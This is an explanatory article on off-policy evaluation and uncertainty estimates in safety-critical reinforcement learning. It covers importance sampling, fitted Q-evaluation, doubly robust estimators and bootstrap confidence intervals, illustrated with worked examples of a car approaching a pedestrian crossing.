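# Off-policy evaluation and bootstrapped value estimates in safety-critical reinforcement learning

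## What is being estimated, and where the uncertainty comes from

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a controller learns from numerical rewards how to make a sequence of decisions. Each decision affects the situation in which the next one is made, so the controller needs an estimate of each action's long-term effects. A wrong estimate that would only lose points in a video game can injure someone on a road or in a hospital ward. In those settings, engineers and doctors often have to judge a new way of acting from records of an old one, because a trial run could cause the harm they want to avoid.

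Two families of methods quantify the uncertainty in value estimates. Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of an untried policy from data collected under a different policy, and some of these methods also give a confidence interval. The other family, which began with bootstrapped DQN in 2016, trains many estimators for the same task and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Both families use the same few definitions.

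### One crossing, with numbers

A car is approaching a pedestrian crossing where a parked van hides the kerb. The usual mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward after each action, and the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The state therefore has to include the car's speed, because the same action at the same spot leads to different next states for a fast car and a slow one.

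The numbers in this example are invented. Near the van, the car can hold its speed or slow down, and slowing reduces the reward by 1 point for lost time. A pedestrian steps out on one pass in ten. If nobody steps out, the car drives on and receives 10. If somebody does, the car brakes. A slow car always stops in time and receives 0. A fast car hits the pedestrian in one of ten such cases, for a reward of −100, and otherwise receives 0. The episode then ends.

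A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, possibly at random. "Always slow down near the van" is a policy, and so is "slow down on half of all passes". The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment on, with each later reward shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The Q-value of an action, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy π from then on. It obeys the Bellman equation:

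$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s',a') \,\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the policy picks there. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next, averaged over everything that might come next. For the best possible policy, the value of the best next action, $\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$, replaces $Q^\pi(s',a')$.

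With γ at 0.9, hard braking in front of a pedestrian is worth 0.1 × (−100) = −10, and driving over a clear crossing is worth 10. Holding speed near the van is then worth 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10)) = 7.2, while slowing down is worth −1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0) = 7.1, so holding speed is better by 0.1. A penalty of −100 is arguably far too mild for hitting a person, but that is a problem with the designer's choice of rewards, which no measure of statistical uncertainty will detect.

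The arithmetic assumed known probabilities. Suppose instead that we have only a log of 10,000 passes by human drivers, who slowed down on all but 100 of them. On ten of those 100 fast passes, the driver had to brake for a pedestrian, and one of the ten ended in a collision. The drivers' habit is the behaviour policy, which produced the data. "Always hold speed" is the target policy, whose value we want to estimate. The estimate of 7.2 now rests on those ten braking events. If the true collision rate in such events is three in ten, holding speed is worth 5.4, and if it is zero, 8.1.

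### Deep Q-learning

Real tasks have far too many states for a table of Q-values. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih et al., 2013) replaced the table with a neural network, called a Q-network. It took the last four screen images of an Atari game as the state and returned one Q-value for each available action. The method, deep Q-learning or DQN, outperformed all earlier approaches on six of the seven games tested.

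Training works on single transitions: a state, an action, the reward, and the next state. For each one the program computes a temporal-difference target,

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-)$$

and then nudges the network's weights θ so that $Q(s,a;\theta)$ moves closer to $y$. This looks like ordinary regression, except that the network supplies part of its own labels. As the weights change, so do the targets.

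A replay memory and a target network keep this from diverging. The replay memory stores past transitions (the million most recent frames, in the Atari work), and training samples from it at random. Consecutive moments of a game are nearly identical, and random sampling breaks up that correlation. The target network is a second copy of the Q-network, with weights $\theta^-$, used only to compute targets. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) describes the standard arrangement, in which the program copies the current weights into the target network after a set number of steps and keeps them fixed in between. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits the stability of the 2015 version of DQN, which played 49 games, to these two devices.

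Most of the transitions in a replay memory come from older versions of the policy, so DQN learns off-policy, meaning that it estimates the value of one policy from data that other policies produced. The log of human drivers at the crossing is in effect a replay memory that nobody can add to.

To use the same settings for every Atari game, Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. They noted that the program could then no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones. This would be disastrous on a road, because a collision at the crossing would count the same as a moment's delay. Holding speed would score higher than slowing down even if every encounter with a pedestrian ended in a collision.

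### Two meanings of "bootstrapping"

A temporal-difference target is calculated using the estimated value of the next state, which is called bootstrapping. Monte Carlo methods instead wait until the episode ends and average the observed returns. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes this difference as a tradeoff. Monte Carlo estimates are unbiased, but each return depends on chance events at every step until the end of the episode. A temporal-difference target depends on fewer chance events, so it varies less, but it includes any error in the next state's estimate.

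The statistical bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced, is a different method that treats the dataset as a stand-in for the population it came from. One draws a new dataset of the same size from the original, with replacement, recomputes the estimate, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results indicates how much the estimate might have differed with another dataset. When the ten hard-braking events in the log are resampled, about 35% of the new sets contain no collision and give holding speed a value of 8.1. About 39% contain exactly one collision and give 7.2, and the rest contain two or more and give 6.3 or less.

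The two senses of *bootstrap* often appear together in this literature, and *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) acknowledges in a footnote that it overloads the term. From here on, *bootstrap* means resampling, and *temporal-difference target* refers to the other sense. Bootstrapped DQN takes its name from the statistical sense, although in the Atari runs Osband and colleagues gave every estimator all of the data, without resampling. Kostrikov and Nachum (2020) observe in *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation* that such methods differ greatly in practice from Efron's procedure and that the theory behind that procedure does not readily carry over to them.

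Temporal-difference targets carry uncertainty about later values back to earlier states. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* works through an example with four states and two actions, "up" and "down". The learner has practically unlimited data on every state and action except "down" in state 4, which it has tried once. If only the next reward counts, only the value of that action is uncertain. If the next two rewards count, some of the uncertainty spreads to "up" in state 4 and "down" in state 3, because both can lead back to the untested choice. As the horizon grows, the uncertainty reaches earlier states but weakens with each step.

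The same thing happens at the crossing, where an error of 10 points in the value of hard braking becomes an error of 0.9 in the value of holding speed, because the pedestrian appears on one pass in ten and discounting removes a tenth of what remains. A method that based its confidence on visit counts would count 100 fast passes near the van, without accounting for the estimate's dependence on ten events one step later. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) lists the reliance on estimated targets and the constantly shifting learning problem among the reasons why accurate uncertainty estimates are hard to get in reinforcement learning.

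### Uncertainty of what kind, and about what

Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that remains however much data there is. Even a perfectly informed driver could not say whether a pedestrian will step out on a particular pass. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2018) gives a similar example of a robot that will sometimes be unable to tell whether the pedestrian ahead is about to turn left or right, however long it has watched pedestrians. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) traces aleatoric uncertainty in reinforcement learning to random rewards, random transitions and the policy's own random choices. Epistemic uncertainty is the kind that more data would remove. For example, the collision rate of a fast car is a fixed number that is unknown only because too few braking events have been observed. Lütjens and colleagues give the example of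 a robot that was trained among cooperative pedestrians and meets an uncooperative one.

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can differ greatly in size. If the car holds speed, the return is 9 on most passes, 0 on some, and −90 on one pass in a hundred, so its standard deviation is about 10. This spread is aleatoric and will be the same after a million passes. The epistemic uncertainty is the standard error of the estimated mean return, 7.2. It is about 0.85 with ten braking events and would fall below 0.09 with a thousand. A single "uncertainty" figure from a network is of little use unless the reader knows which of the two it measures.

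"Coverage" also has two meanings. Kostrikov and Nachum prove that their bootstrap intervals become correct as data accumulate, provided that every state and action the target policy can reach has some fixed minimum probability in the data. They call this condition sufficient coverage. They also write that an interval "under-covers" when it contains the true value less often than it should. It is clearer to call the condition on the data "data support" and the property of the interval "interval coverage". A 90% interval has correct coverage if, over many datasets of the same kind, nine in ten of the intervals contain the true value. Checking this requires knowing the true value, so researchers do it mostly in simulation. Kostrikov and Nachum drew 200 datasets from a small simulated task and counted how many of the resulting intervals contained the true value.

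A natural measure of data support is how much more often a state and action would occur under the target policy than in the data. At the crossing, "always hold speed" would produce a hard-braking event on one pass in ten, and the log has one per thousand passes, a ratio of 100. Had the drivers always slowed down, the ratio would be infinite. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026), a survey of guarantees that hold with a stated probability, explains that a large ratio increases the amount of data a learner needs, however simple the task is otherwise. With an infinite ratio, no method can reliably improve on the old policy without further assumptions. Poor support is a property of the log and need not lead to poor interval coverage, which is a fault in the method. A method can maintain coverage despite poor support by returning a very wide interval.

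It also matters whether the doubt concerns one action or a whole policy. A car that must choose now needs the uncertainty of two Q-values in one state. A hospital deciding whether to adopt a treatment rule needs the uncertainty of a single number, the rule's average value over all the patients who will come in. Kostrikov and Nachum define that number as

$$\rho(\pi) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

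where the expectation runs over starting states as well as over everything that follows, and the factor $(1-\gamma)$ brings the sum back to the scale of a single reward. Confidence in one does not imply confidence in the other. If the car meets a parked van on one trip in fifty, a standard error of 0.85 at the van adds only about 0.02 to the standard error of the average trip. The policy's value can look precisely known while the one decision that might kill somebody rests on ten events.

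### Adding uncertainty to explore, subtracting it to be careful

Much of the early work on value uncertainty had nothing to do with safety. Its aim was exploration: getting a learner to try actions it knows little about, in case they turn out well. DQN as first published explored by taking a random action some of the time, which uses no information about what the network does or does not know. A better-directed explorer scores each action by

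$$\bar Q(s,a) + \beta\, u(s,a)$$

where $\bar Q$ is the estimated value, $u$ its epistemic uncertainty, and β a positive number. Under this score a poorly known action gets the benefit of the doubt. With a negative β the same formula describes a cautious controller, one that marks an action down for being poorly known. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) a single coefficient plays both parts: positive values give an approximate upper confidence bound on the value, and negative ones a lower bound.

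At the crossing, the sign of β determines whether the car slows down. Slowing down scores 7.1 in both cases, because the log leaves almost no uncertainty about its value. Holding speed scores 7.2 + 0.85 = 8.05 when β is 1, so the car holds its speed, but only 6.35 when β is −1, so the car slows. Holding speed makes sense for exploration, because fast passes would provide data on the missing collision rate. Outside a simulator, collecting that data would endanger real pedestrians, so nobody should run this explorer there.

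Lütjens and colleagues used both signs in one simulated training run. Their robot chose among eleven short manoeuvres by minimising a cost: a weighted sum of the predicted collision probability, the variance of that prediction across many network outputs, and the time to the goal. Early in training the weight on the variance was −50,000. Because the robot minimised the sum, a negative weight made uncertain manoeuvres attractive. The weight then rose steadily to +200, at which point the robot steered away from what it could not predict. Their reason for starting negative was practical, as a robot that shuns uncertainty from the outset seldom finds the best policy. (In a cost the signs are the reverse of those in a reward, which is an easy way to misread these papers.)

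The same contrast applies to whole policies. *CoinDICE* (2020), a method for computing confidence intervals on policy values, suggests maximising the upper bound when exploring and the lower bound when only a fixed dataset is available. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes optimism as pushing a learner outside the region covered by its data, and pessimism, which lowers an estimate according to its uncertainty, as keeping the learner inside that region.

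Whether to use the lower or upper bound depends partly on how long the learner will be in use. In *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025) studied the simplest setting, repeated choice among a few options with some old data to start from. The lower bound is suitable for a short deployment. The upper bound explores too much at first but does better over a long deployment, because what the learner discovers early improves its later choices. Pessimism isn't always better with a fixed dataset, either. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) cites a result for the same simple setting in which greedy, optimistic and pessimistic choices all have the best possible worst-case guarantee. Pessimism does well when the old policy often chose good options, and optimism may do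 better when it rarely did. The case for caution in driving or hospital care therefore rests less on average performance than on how severe the bad outcomes are.

Exploration also tolerates more error in $u$ than caution does. An explorer that overestimates its uncertainty about an action tries the action and gets new data, which reduces the error. In Steier's terms, an exploring learner builds its own data support, whereas a learner with a fixed dataset inherits its support and cannot improve it. If a cautious car's $u$ for holding speed came out at 0.05 instead of 0.85, the score would be 7.15, the car would keep its speed past the van, and nothing in the log would correct the error.

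## Estimating a new policy's value from recorded data

There are two main ways to estimate a target policy's value from a log. One gives more weight to recorded episodes that the target policy would have produced more often. The other uses the log to learn what each action leads to, then calculates the policy's value from that.

A made-up example with eight drives shows both. In each drive, the driver passes two parked vans, one after the other, and at each van holds speed or slows down with equal probability. Slowing down earns 4 points. Holding speed earns 5 if nobody steps out and 0 if the driver has to brake hard. The discount factor is 1, and the target policy holds speed at both vans.

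| Drive | First van | Reward | Second van | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hold | 5 | hold | 5 |
| 2 | hold | 5 | hold | 5 |
| 3 | hold | 5 | hold | 0 |
| 4 | hold | 0 | slow | 4 |
| 5 | slow | 4 | hold | 5 |
| 6 | slow | 4 | hold | 0 |
| 7 | slow | 4 | slow | 4 |
| 8 | slow | 4 | slow | 4 |

Someone steps out at three out of ten vans, so holding speed earns 3.5 on average and the target policy's true value is 7.

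### Importance sampling

Importance sampling multiplies each return by a weight: the probability of the recorded actions under the target policy π, divided by their probability under the behaviour policy $\pi_b$. For $n$ episodes of $H$ steps,

$$\rho_{1:t} = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \frac{\pi(a_k\mid s_k)}{\pi_b(a_k\mid s_k)}, \qquad \hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho^{(i)}_{1:H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1} r^{(i)}_t$$

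Pedestrians behave the same way under both policies, so their probabilities cancel out of the ratio and the method needs no model of them. Only drives 1 to 3 match the target policy at both vans, so each has weight 2 × 2 = 4 and the other five have weight 0. The estimate is 4 × (10 + 10 + 5) / 8 = 12.5, although no drive can earn more than 10. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021) note in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* that importance-sampling estimates can fall outside the range of possible returns. It happened here because three drives matched when the expected number was two, so the weights add up to 12 instead of 8.

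A reward cannot depend on later actions, so per-decision importance sampling multiplies the reward at step $t$ by only $\rho_{1:t}$, which reduces the noise. The first van then contributes 2 × 15 / 8 = 3.75 and the second 4 × 10 / 8 = 5, for a total of 8.75.

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes, which gives 25 / 3 = 8.33. The weighted per-decision version does this separately at each step and gives 3.75 + 3.33 = 7.08. The weighted versions always stay within the range of the observed rewards, but they are biased in small samples. For example, if only one drive matched, the estimate would be that drive's return. The bias disappears as data accumulate. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) describes the weighted per-decision version as the most practical of the family.

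All these versions need the behaviour policy's action probabilities, and the behaviour policy must sometimes take every action the target policy would take. The analyst must also not have derived the target policy from the same episodes, or the estimate will be too high. Importance sampling does not need the Markov property. Chandak and colleagues prove that it remains valid when the recorded observations are only part of the true state, provided that the action probabilities are known. They usually are known for a computer program, but someone has to estimate them for doctors, which can introduce bias. Doctors may also act on information missing from the record, a problem that a later section covers.

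### Long horizons and effective sample size

Suppose that an episode has ten decisions instead of two, and that the behaviour policy picks the target's action half the time at each. The chance of a complete match is 1 in 1,024. Of 10,000 recorded episodes, about 10 will match, each with weight 1,024, and the other 9,990 get weight zero. With 20 decisions, the chance is about one in a million. A log of 10,000 episodes then contains no match 99% of the time, and ordinary importance sampling returns zero. In the remaining 1% of cases, the estimate is typically about 105 times the return of the single matching episode. The estimator is still unbiased, since its estimates would average to the true value over many such logs, but in practice nobody has that many.

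In this example the weight has mean 1 and variance $2^H - 1$, so the variance roughly doubles with every added decision. How fast it grows depends on how much the policies differ. If the behaviour policy picked the target's action nine times in ten, about 3,500 of the 10,000 ten-step episodes would match.

The effective sample size summarises how much of the log an estimate really uses:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

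where $w_i$ is the weight of episode $i$. Equal weights give $n$, and one dominant weight gives a number close to 1. For the eight drives it is 12² / (3 × 16) = 3, and for the ten-step log about 10. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) reports this figure beside its estimates and warns the reader when it is low. An experiment in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* shows how far it can fall: 500 recorded trajectories had an effective sample size of about 1.5.

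A low effective sample size is a good reason to distrust an importance-sampling estimate, but a high one is weaker evidence in its favour. In the earlier log of 10,000 passes by a single van, the effective sample size is 100, one for each fast pass. Because it is calculated only from the weights, it does not show that the estimate depends on a single recorded collision, and neither does a simple visit count.

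### The direct method and fitted Q-evaluation

The direct method estimates how the environment behaves and evaluates the target policy in that estimated environment. The model-based version counts or fits the transition probabilities and average rewards, then simulates the policy or solves the Bellman equation. Fitted Q-evaluation skips the model and learns Q-values by repeated regression. Starting from $\hat Q_0 = 0$, each round computes a temporal-difference target for every recorded transition and fits a new function to those targets:

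$$y_i = r_i + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a'\mid s'_i)\,\hat Q_{k-1}(s'_i,a'), \qquad \hat Q_k = \arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(s_i,a_i)-y_i\big)^2$$

$N$ is the number of transitions and $\mathcal F$ is the set of candidate functions for the regression, such as all linear functions of some features or all functions a given neural network can represent. The procedure resembles deep Q-learning, except that it uses the target policy's choice of action instead of the maximum over actions. The value estimate is the average of the final $\hat Q$ over starting states and the target policy's first actions.

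This takes two rounds on the eight drives. Nothing follows the second van, so the Q-value of holding speed there is the average reward of the five drives that did so, which is (5 + 5 + 0 + 5 + 0) / 5 = 3. Four drives held speed at the first van, and their targets are 5 + 3, 5 + 3, 5 + 3 and 0 + 3, which average 6.75. The model-based version gives the same number because it adds the same averages. Kostrikov and Nachum point out that the two are mathematically equivalent, even with some kinds of function approximation.

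The estimate of 6.75 uses drives 5 and 6, which importance sampling discarded. Their drivers slowed at the first van, but these drives still show what happens when a driver holds speed at the second. Combining parts of different episodes lets fitted Q-evaluation handle long horizons, but it relies entirely on the Markov property. If drivers who hold speed at the first van reach the second one faster, and the log does not record speed, drives 5 and 6 are misleading evidence about those drivers, and adding more drives to the log would not correct the error.

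Even with a complete state, the direct method is biased in small samples. Suppose a car in a queue incurs a penalty of 1 point per minute and has an even chance of staying put each minute. With γ at 0.9, the expected discounted penalty is 1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) = 1.82. An analyst who has watched two such minutes estimates the chance of staying at 0, ½ or 1, with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. The corresponding penalty estimates are 1, 1.82 and 10, which average 3.66, about twice the true value. The bias shrinks as data accumulate.

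Bias from missing data is harder to remove. Kostrikov and Nachum explain that when the log contains no example of an action in some state, the estimate comes from the analyst's prior assumptions. In fitted Q-evaluation, that assumption can be hard to spot because it is just the Q-function's initial value. With a neural network, it is whatever value the network extrapolates. A function class that cannot represent the true values adds further error. Jiang and Li say this error is generally hard to quantify from the data, which they regard as the main reason not to trust regression estimates.

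### When fitted Q-evaluation is consistent

An estimator is consistent if it approaches the true value as the dataset grows. For fitted Q-evaluation with linear functions, Hao, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference*, prove consistency under two conditions. One is data support, in the sense that the recorded states and actions vary in every direction of the feature space. The other is Bellman completeness: for every function $f$ in the class $\mathcal F$, the function

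$$(\mathcal B^\pi f)(s,a) = \mathbb E\left[\,r + \gamma f(s',a')\,\right], \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')$$

must also be in $\mathcal F$. Under these conditions the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, its distribution approaches a normal curve, and in large samples no unbiased estimator has a smaller variance. The normal approximation is one basis for the confidence intervals in the next section.

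Completeness is a stronger requirement than realisability, which only requires the class to contain the true Q-function. Fitted Q-evaluation approaches the true Q-function through a series of intermediate functions, and the regression has to represent each of them. A table with one entry per state-action pair can represent any function, so it is always complete. Enlarging a smaller class does not necessarily make it complete, because for every added function $f$, the class must also contain $\mathcal B^\pi f$.

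Van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, trace the problem to a mismatch between the two steps of each round. Computing the targets shrinks errors measured over the states that the target policy visits, but the regression keeps errors small over the states in the log. When those states differ, a full round can enlarge the error.

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) proved in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that a cleverer algorithm than fitted Q-evaluation could not avoid this weakness. They built a problem in which the Q-function of every policy is exactly linear in $d$ known features and the data cover the features as evenly as possible, yet any algorithm needs on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples to estimate a policy's value with useful accuracy.

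In the construction, each of the $H$ levels has $d/2$ ordinary states, which the data sample evenly, and one special state, which the data never contain. The special state's features are the sum of the ordinary states' features divided by $\sqrt{d/2}$. If all the ordinary states at a level have the same value, linearity makes the special state's value $\sqrt{d/2}$ times as large, and the ordinary states one level earlier have that same larger value. With eight features, the value doubles at every level, and so does any error in it. The problem has two versions, one in which the policy's value is 1 and one in which it is 0. The special states' rewards differ between the versions, but the data never include those rewards. With ten levels, the recorded data differ only in the final rewards of the ordinary states, which are random draws of +1 or −1 with a mean of 1/1,024 in the first version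 and 0 in the second. Telling the two versions apart takes around a million samples with ten levels and around a trillion with 20.

Wang and colleagues also find that ruling this out requires either a log close to what the target policy would produce or a complete function class. Neither condition is easy to check from a log, and completeness is an odd condition to require of a neural network.

Van der Laan and Kallus avoid the completeness requirement by estimating $w(s,a)$, the frequency ratio introduced earlier as a measure of data support. The policy's value, on the scale of a single reward, is then the average of $w(s,a)\,r$ over the log. The function class must contain the true ratio but need not be complete, because each round of fitting shrinks the error by the factor γ on the same measure that the regression uses. This is consistent with the lower bound because the method requires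 data support for every state the target policy reaches, and the special states have none. When support is missing, a variant of the method counts rewards only up to the first unsupported action. If no reward is negative, the result is a lower bound on the policy's value. To meet that condition at the crossing, one would have to add 100 to every reward, which amounts to assuming a collision wherever the log lacks support.

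Choosing actions at random does not guarantee data support either. In the economics survey's experiment, one log came from an A/B test that gave every action a nonzero chance of being chosen, yet 75% of the best candidate policy's visits were at discount levels below the log's first percentile. Fitted Q-evaluation's ranking of the candidates had a correlation of −0.04 with the true ranking. Its error for the best policy was 0.23, while the true values of all the candidates spanned only 0.34.

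### The doubly robust estimator

The doubly robust estimator starts from a fitted Q-function and uses importance sampling only to correct its errors. Jiang and Li extended it from single decisions to sequences with a recursion that runs backwards through each episode. Starting from $V_{\text{DR}}^{0}=0$,

$$V_{\text{DR}}^{H+1-t} = \hat V(s_t) + \rho_t\left(r_t + \gamma V_{\text{DR}}^{H-t} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\right)$$

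where $\rho_t$ is the probability ratio for step $t$ alone and $\hat V(s_t)$ is the average of $\hat Q(s_t,\cdot)$ under the target policy. The bracket compares what happened with what $\hat Q$ predicted. Setting $\hat Q$ to zero everywhere gives back per-decision importance sampling.

The Q-function should be estimated from separate data, so suppose that an estimate from an older log gives holding speed a value of 6 at the first van and 3 at the second. Drive 1 earned 5 at each van, so its estimate is 3 + 2 × (5 − 3) = 7 from the second van onward and 6 + 2 × (5 + 7 − 6) = 18 for the whole drive. The estimates for drives 2, 3 and 4 are 18, −2 and 0. Drives 5 to 8 departed from the target policy at the first van, so their corrections have weight zero and each estimate is 6. The average over all eight drives is 7.25.

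When the action probabilities are known, the doubly robust estimator is unbiased however poor $\hat Q$ is, and a good $\hat Q$ reduces its variance. It is called doubly robust because, when both the ratios and the values are estimated, only one of them needs to be right in large samples. But even a perfect $\hat Q$ does not eliminate the variance. In Jiang and Li's variance formula, the error of $\hat Q$ appears in only one term, while other terms contain the randomness in rewards and transitions, multiplied by squared importance weights. On simulated robots with episodes of 1,000 steps, *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) found doubly robust and per-decision importance-sampling estimates unstable and often far from the truth.

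A deterministic target policy causes a less visible failure. Half of the drives above contributed only the guess of 6 from the older log. As *Counterfactual Tool Ranking* points out, if no recorded action matches the target policy, the whole estimate comes from the model. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) had this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. Their estimate favoured the learned policy over the doctors, but they warned that it often came from the fitted values alone and chose to rely on qualitative comparisons.

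### Choosing an estimator

*Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) is still the broadest comparison. It tested 33 estimators in eight simulated environments, where the true values were found by running each target policy 10,000 times. No estimator was consistently best. MAGIC combined with fitted Q-evaluation came within 10% of the best result most often, in 30% of conditions, compared with 23.7% for fitted Q-evaluation alone and 4.7% for weighted per-decision importance sampling. MAGIC, from *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016), uses doubly robust corrections for part of an episode and fitted values for the rest.

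Some of their findings contradict common advice. Doubly robust methods often did worse than plain regression when data were scarce and the policies differed greatly, or when the environment was random. They had a clear advantage when data were plentiful or when the recorded state left out important information. The horizon mattered less than many assume. Lengthening it made errors about 10 times larger, while a comparable increase in the difference between the policies made them 100 times larger. Model-based estimates did well in small problems with ample data but were among the worst with images as input. In Enduro, an Atari racing game with a horizon of 1,000 steps, no direct method convincingly beat averaging the logged returns.

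In *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation*, Yu, Li and Zhou (2026) compared six standard estimators with their own, InCOPE, on very small datasets from four simulated domains. One domain was a model of sepsis treatment derived from intensive-care records. InCOPE is a network trained on thousands of synthetic evaluation problems with known answers. The table gives mean absolute errors in each domain's own reward units.

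| Estimator | Navigation | Tumour treatment | Vehicle dispatch | Sepsis treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted per-decision importance sampling | 1.519 | 1.229 | 0.566 | 0.199 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.982 | 2.329 | 13.248 | 0.467 |
| Model-based | 0.953 | 1.686 | 1.368 | 0.211 |
| Model-based with importance-sampling correction | 0.990 | 2.083 | 8.578 | 0.361 |
| InCOPE, trained per domain | 0.765 | 0.682 | 0.318 | 0.065 |

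Importance sampling beat fitted Q-evaluation in three of the four domains, nearly the reverse of the earlier ranking. This is probably because these datasets had between 4 and 160 trajectories, so a table of Q-values would have had many empty entries. OPERA, which blends several estimators, did about as badly as fitted Q-evaluation.

Yu and colleagues also trained a version of InCOPE that received no recorded data, only the target policy and the task's basic settings. Its error was 0.093 on sepsis treatment and 0.812 on navigation. The comparison is rough because the test sets differed, but these errors were lower than those of every standard estimator that used recorded data. Most of InCOPE's advantage in those two domains therefore comes from the similarity between the synthetic training problems and the test problems. When the researchers replaced the rewards in the training problems with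 random numbers, the error on tumour treatment rose from 0.66 to 3.83. A hospital would need to know how closely the synthetic patients resembled its own.

Sometimes it is enough to know which of several policies is best, and ranking policies correctly is easier than estimating their values accurately. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) ranked learned policies by their estimated values. For algorithms that keep a policy close to the behaviour policy, the correlation with the true ranking was above 0.9 on most tasks. On simulated walking tasks, the correlation was low for an algorithm without that constraint. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that a ranking is not enough for deployment, because someone also has to judge the cost and danger of the top-ranked policy.

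Fitted Q-evaluation also requires choosing the network size, regularisation and other settings. In ordinary regression, one could compare the errors of the candidate models on held-out data. Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, explain why the squared temporal-difference error is a poor way to choose between candidate Q-functions. It equals the error of interest plus the variance of the target, which depends on the candidate. At the single-van crossing, the correct Q-function gives a clear road 10 and a pedestrian −10, which adds a variance of about 29 for every fast pass, while a wrong Q-function that gives both the same value adds none. Their method instead multiplies each candidate's temporal-difference errors by its differences from each other candidate, averages the products on held-out data, subtracts a penalty,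 and chooses the candidate whose worst score is smallest.

Medical studies often report several estimators together. For example, *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) gives model-based, fitted Q, weighted importance-sampling and weighted doubly robust estimates for each policy. Disagreement among them is a warning, but agreement can be weak evidence that they are accurate. The doubly robust estimate reuses the fitted Q-values and stays close to them when few recorded actions match the target policy. The model-based estimate comes from a model fitted to the same transitions, so it has the same gaps. Only weighted importance sampling uses no fitted values, and with an effective sample size of 1.5 it cannot confirm the other estimates.

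## Putting a confidence interval on the estimate

A single estimate, such as 6.75 for the eight drives, does not show how far it may be from the truth. The survey *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides methods for putting an interval around an off-policy estimate into concentration inequalities, normal approximations, the bootstrap and empirical likelihood. The bootstrap suits fitted Q-evaluation well because it only requires rerunning the estimator on altered data.

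### Resampling the log, step by step

Hao and colleagues start with $K$ recorded episodes and the estimate $\hat v$ that fitted Q-evaluation gives for all of them. A 90% interval then takes five steps:

1. Draw $K$ episodes from the log at random, with replacement.
2. Run fitted Q-evaluation on the new log, including every round of regression, to get a new estimate $\hat v^*$.
3. Record the error $e = \hat v^* - \hat v$.
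4. Repeat this many times (100 in their main experiments) and find the values $q_{0.05}$ and $q_{0.95}$ below which 5% and 95% of the errors fall.
5. Report the interval $[\hat v - q_{0.95},\ \hat v - q_{0.05}]$.

Suppose a resample of the eight drives contains drives 1, 4, 7 and 8 once and drives 2 and 5 twice. Holding speed then earns 3.75 on average at the first van and 5 at the second, so the estimate is 8.75 and the error is +2. Another resample contains drives 1, 4, 7 and 8 once and drives 3 and 6 twice, which gives an estimate of 4.75 and an error of −2. Over many resamples, the errors have a standard deviation of about 1.7. The 90% interval is therefore more than five points wide, for a quantity that can only be between 0 and 10.

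The subtraction in the last step corrects for bias. The bootstrap assumes that $\hat v^*$ differs from $\hat v$ the way $\hat v$ differs from the true value. If the resampled estimates tend to be a point too high, the original estimate probably is too, so the subtraction moves the interval down by a point. *Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2016) leaves out the subtraction and uses the 5th percentile of the resampled estimates as a lower bound. Both papers call their method a percentile bootstrap, but the two methods give different intervals when the errors are skewed.

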